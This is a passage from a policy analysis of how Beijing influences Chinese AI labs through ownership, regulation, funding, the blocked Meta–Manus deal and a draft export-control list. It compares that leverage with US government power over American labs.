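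Nearly all the outside investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The exception was a state fund for the AI industry, which invested directly and kept its votes. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* reports that the fund invested 1 billion yuan and is also exempt from the five-year rule. At DeepSeek's valuation of about 400 billion yuan, that would buy roughly 0.25% of the company. This is far too little to outvote Liang, but the state got better terms than Tencent, which invested ten times as much.

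A second funding round in November valued DeepSeek at about $92 billion. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the new investors hold 17.3% of the company through one partnership. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, supplied 7.7% of the partnership's money, so its share of DeepSeek is about 1.3%. State-owned China Telecom also invested.

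Other Chinese developers have many more foreign owners. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ByteDance, which created TikTok, has said that global investors own about 60% of it. Moonshot is still private, but Alibaba bought a large stake in 2024, so Alibaba's foreign shareholders have an indirect claim on it. China restricts foreign ownership of internet companies, so foreigners usually own shares in a Cayman Islands company that has contracts with the Chinese business. If Beijing declared those contracts invalid, foreigners could lose their claim on the profits.

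How much of a Chinese company's profit stays in China depends heavily on who owns it. China taxes recognized high-technology companies at 15%. If foreigners own 60% of ByteDance, about 49 cents of each dollar of its profit stays in China, including tax. If Chinese investors own 95% of DeepSeek, about 96 cents does. The rough figure for an American lab was 69 cents, but it also covers the lab's suppliers, some of which are foreign.

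### What Beijing can do without owning a lab

Chinese regulation of AI began with what people see and read. Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that controlling information was a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Developers must file their models with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, and the models must "uphold core socialist values", as Drexel notes. In 2026 some major platforms suspended their human-like role-play features while they reviewed new requirements, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But the generative AI rules of 2023 exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese lab that used AGI only for its own research might have nothing to file. Similarly, an American lab that kept AGI for internal use would have no release date to start Washington's 30 days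 of early access.

The state can also buy a special share, a very small stake with unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in China and gained one of its three board seats. The state fund's stake in DeepSeek is similar, though it gives the fund votes and apparently no board seat.

Officials often just tell companies what they want. In April 2026 China's top planning agency quietly instructed Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to take American capital without clearance, according to Lazarus. In July, Reuters reported that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Party committees inside companies are another channel, but outsiders rarely learn what the committees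 ask for.

Money and computing power give the state gentler influence. Government-linked investors joined more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to PitchBook data cited by Lazarus. The Cairo Review essay adds that Beijing is pushing the big state-owned companies to build more data centers, and that its latest five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services. A lab that depended on this support would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials. But there is no well-documented case of Beijing taking computing power away from a lab that disobeyed.

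### Beijing's response to the sale of Manus

The best-documented test of Beijing's power involves Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports. The start-up behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The American company Meta bought the start-up that December for $2 billion.

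Chinese officials opened a security review of Meta's purchase of Manus in January. By March, the press was reporting that they had barred two co-founders from leaving the country (The Peninsula, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*, 2026). On April 27 the planning agency prohibited the purchase in a single line and told the parties to withdraw (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). In August Meta moved to unwind the deal fully. By early September the founders were running Manus independently again, although its future ownership was still unclear (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

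Manus had its headquarters abroad and an American owner, Meta, so by the usual tests it had left China. Beijing reversed the sale anyway, apparently because it still had power over the founders. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which may have made it less willing to fight the reversal.

The order was less successful at protecting technology. Meta had started building Manus into its own chatbots and apps in December, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, and its engineers had months to learn how the product worked. There is also no sign that the Chinese government gained the use of Manus. The order stopped a foreign company from owning Manus, and the sellers lost a $2 billion sale.

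### Whether Beijing needs more control

The Cairo Review essay calls China's approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little reason to seize a lab because it can already get most of what it wants by offering contracts and computing power, setting standards, or holding up an approval. According to the essay, officials are likely to keep using these methods even in a crisis, at least at first. They would probably tighten licensing, demand access to models and bring state companies or national laboratories into the work. They would take formal ownership only if that failed, for example because a lab had become indispensable and still resisted.

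According to the essay, heavier state control could also damage the labs Beijing wants to control. Frontier research depends on a small number of engineers who can find well-paid work elsewhere, and on the freedom to try unusual designs. If a nationalized lab lost its best researchers or had to wait for officials' approval, it could fall behind even with all the chips the state could give it. The essay cites China's own policy documents, which emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms, as a sign that Beijing knows the danger.

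The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the Manus decision had a chilling effect on Chinese founders. One likely response is that future founders will leave earlier, before they have built anything Beijing could claim as Chinese technology. Yet DeepSeek raised around 105 billion yuan a few months after the decision, twice what it had first sought, so Chinese investors had clearly not lost interest. The fundraising is better evidence about money than about talent, which is the essay's concern.

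A competing view is that every Chinese lab is already a state asset. Segal points to military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, and writes that the Communist Party is "in command" even though companies' interests sometimes differ from its own. Chinese law supports this view. A 2017 statute requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work, and a lab could hardly sue the defense ministry as Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

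Beijing can demand military work from Chinese labs, but the Cairo Review essay finds no evidence that they have been deeply involved with the military. Anthropic, by contrast, has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. On the public record, American labs do more for their country's military and intelligence agencies than Chinese labs do for theirs.

American officials have accused some Chinese AI companies of helping China's military. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist for helping to modernize the military, a claim Zhipu denied. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence operations, and that it appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers.

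Those mentions are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone can run DeepSeek's published models without the company's help. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, and nobody took this to mean that Meta was working for the Chinese army. But the Chinese military discloses less about its contracts than the Pentagon does, and no Chinese court has published anything like the Anthropic rulings. Most likely, China's armed forces use the labs' published models freely, the labs have done little custom work for them that is publicly known, and the labs would find it very hard to refuse if Beijing insisted.

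### Why many Chinese labs publish their weights

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published the weights of leading models, though Alibaba has kept some of its largest ones closed. American export controls are part of the reason they publish. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, explains that Chinese developers have less access to chips and finance, so they have concentrated on making models efficient and winning users, whom open models attract. Publishing the weights also means that a lab without enough chips to serve the world can let users run the model on their own computers. Alibaba has a further motive, because it can profit when a business runs a free Qwen model on its cloud.

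China gains users and some influence from this, as with Singapore's use of Qwen. Washington's interventions against American labs probably make Chinese models more appealing. Drexel worries that cheap models will also spread the Party's values abroad. That influence is real but fairly easy to remove. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the original had avoided, and published the result.

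In return, China gives up the ability to keep the model from its rivals, since the Pentagon can download the same file as the Chinese army. The labs also give up income, because another company can sell access to a published model while paying the developer little or nothing. In mid-2026 investors valued Zhipu at $95 billion, Moonshot at $30 billion and MiniMax at under $18 billion, according to Jiang and Chen. Even with DeepSeek's November valuation added, the four together were worth about a fifth as much as Anthropic. Weaker models and a shortage of chips must explain some of that difference, so it can't all be attributed to openness.

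### The export-control draft of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) to add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. The export ban would cover models trained on the country's most sensitive data and agents that serve defense, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need an export license.

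The draft also sets thresholds for large models in general, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists them as more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold.

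Kimi K3 would nevertheless be exempt, because the restrictions don't cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A new open release of a restricted model would need a license, but *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports the ministry as saying it would grant one almost automatically. Selling access over the internet would not count as an export, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would. A company using its own cloud abroad could also get an automatic license.

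In June, Washington treated a foreigner's use of Claude as something it could require a license for. Beijing's draft focuses on transfers of the technology itself and does not restrict ordinary use, which suits companies trying to win foreign customers. The commerce ministry consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

The public could comment until November 15, and no final list appears to have come out by early December. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register each export of a listed technology and disclose the recipient, the purpose and the expected price. The CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. The companies did not immediately comment.

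Companies must also register when a foreigner gains control of the owner of a listed Chinese technology. If that rule had existed in 2025 and covered the technology behind Manus, Beijing might have learned of Meta's purchase before it happened.

### The two countries compared

| Gain | American lab | Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| Income | High prices; roughly 70% of profit stays at home | Low prices; from about half of profit (ByteDance) to nearly all (DeepSeek) stays at home |
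| Use | By contract, and a lab can refuse | Free for published models; refusing the state would be hard |
| Denial | Closed weights, though rivals copy the outputs | None for published models; Beijing can block a company's sale |
| Command | Can delay a release; cannot clearly order new work | Broad influence over content, capital and ownership; little known use on research |

The Chinese column describes labs that are several months behind. A follower loses little by publishing a model when American companies have better ones, but a Chinese lab that published the first AGI would give the United States a copy the same day. Beijing would have strong reasons to prevent that. It was already discussing limits on foreign access to unreleased models in July, and officials could start refusing a license they now grant automatically. A Chinese AGI would therefore probably stay closed, and China would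 do much better at denying rivals access than it does today.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, might not mind giving up foreign customers in return for chips and money from the state. According to Jiang and Chen, he told investors in 2026 that the company cared only about making its models more intelligent. He and Beijing are more likely to disagree over what to research next, or how fast to go. Beijing could replace Liang or stop his engineers from leaving the country, as it reportedly did with the founders of Manus, but it would still depend on those engineers to build the next model.
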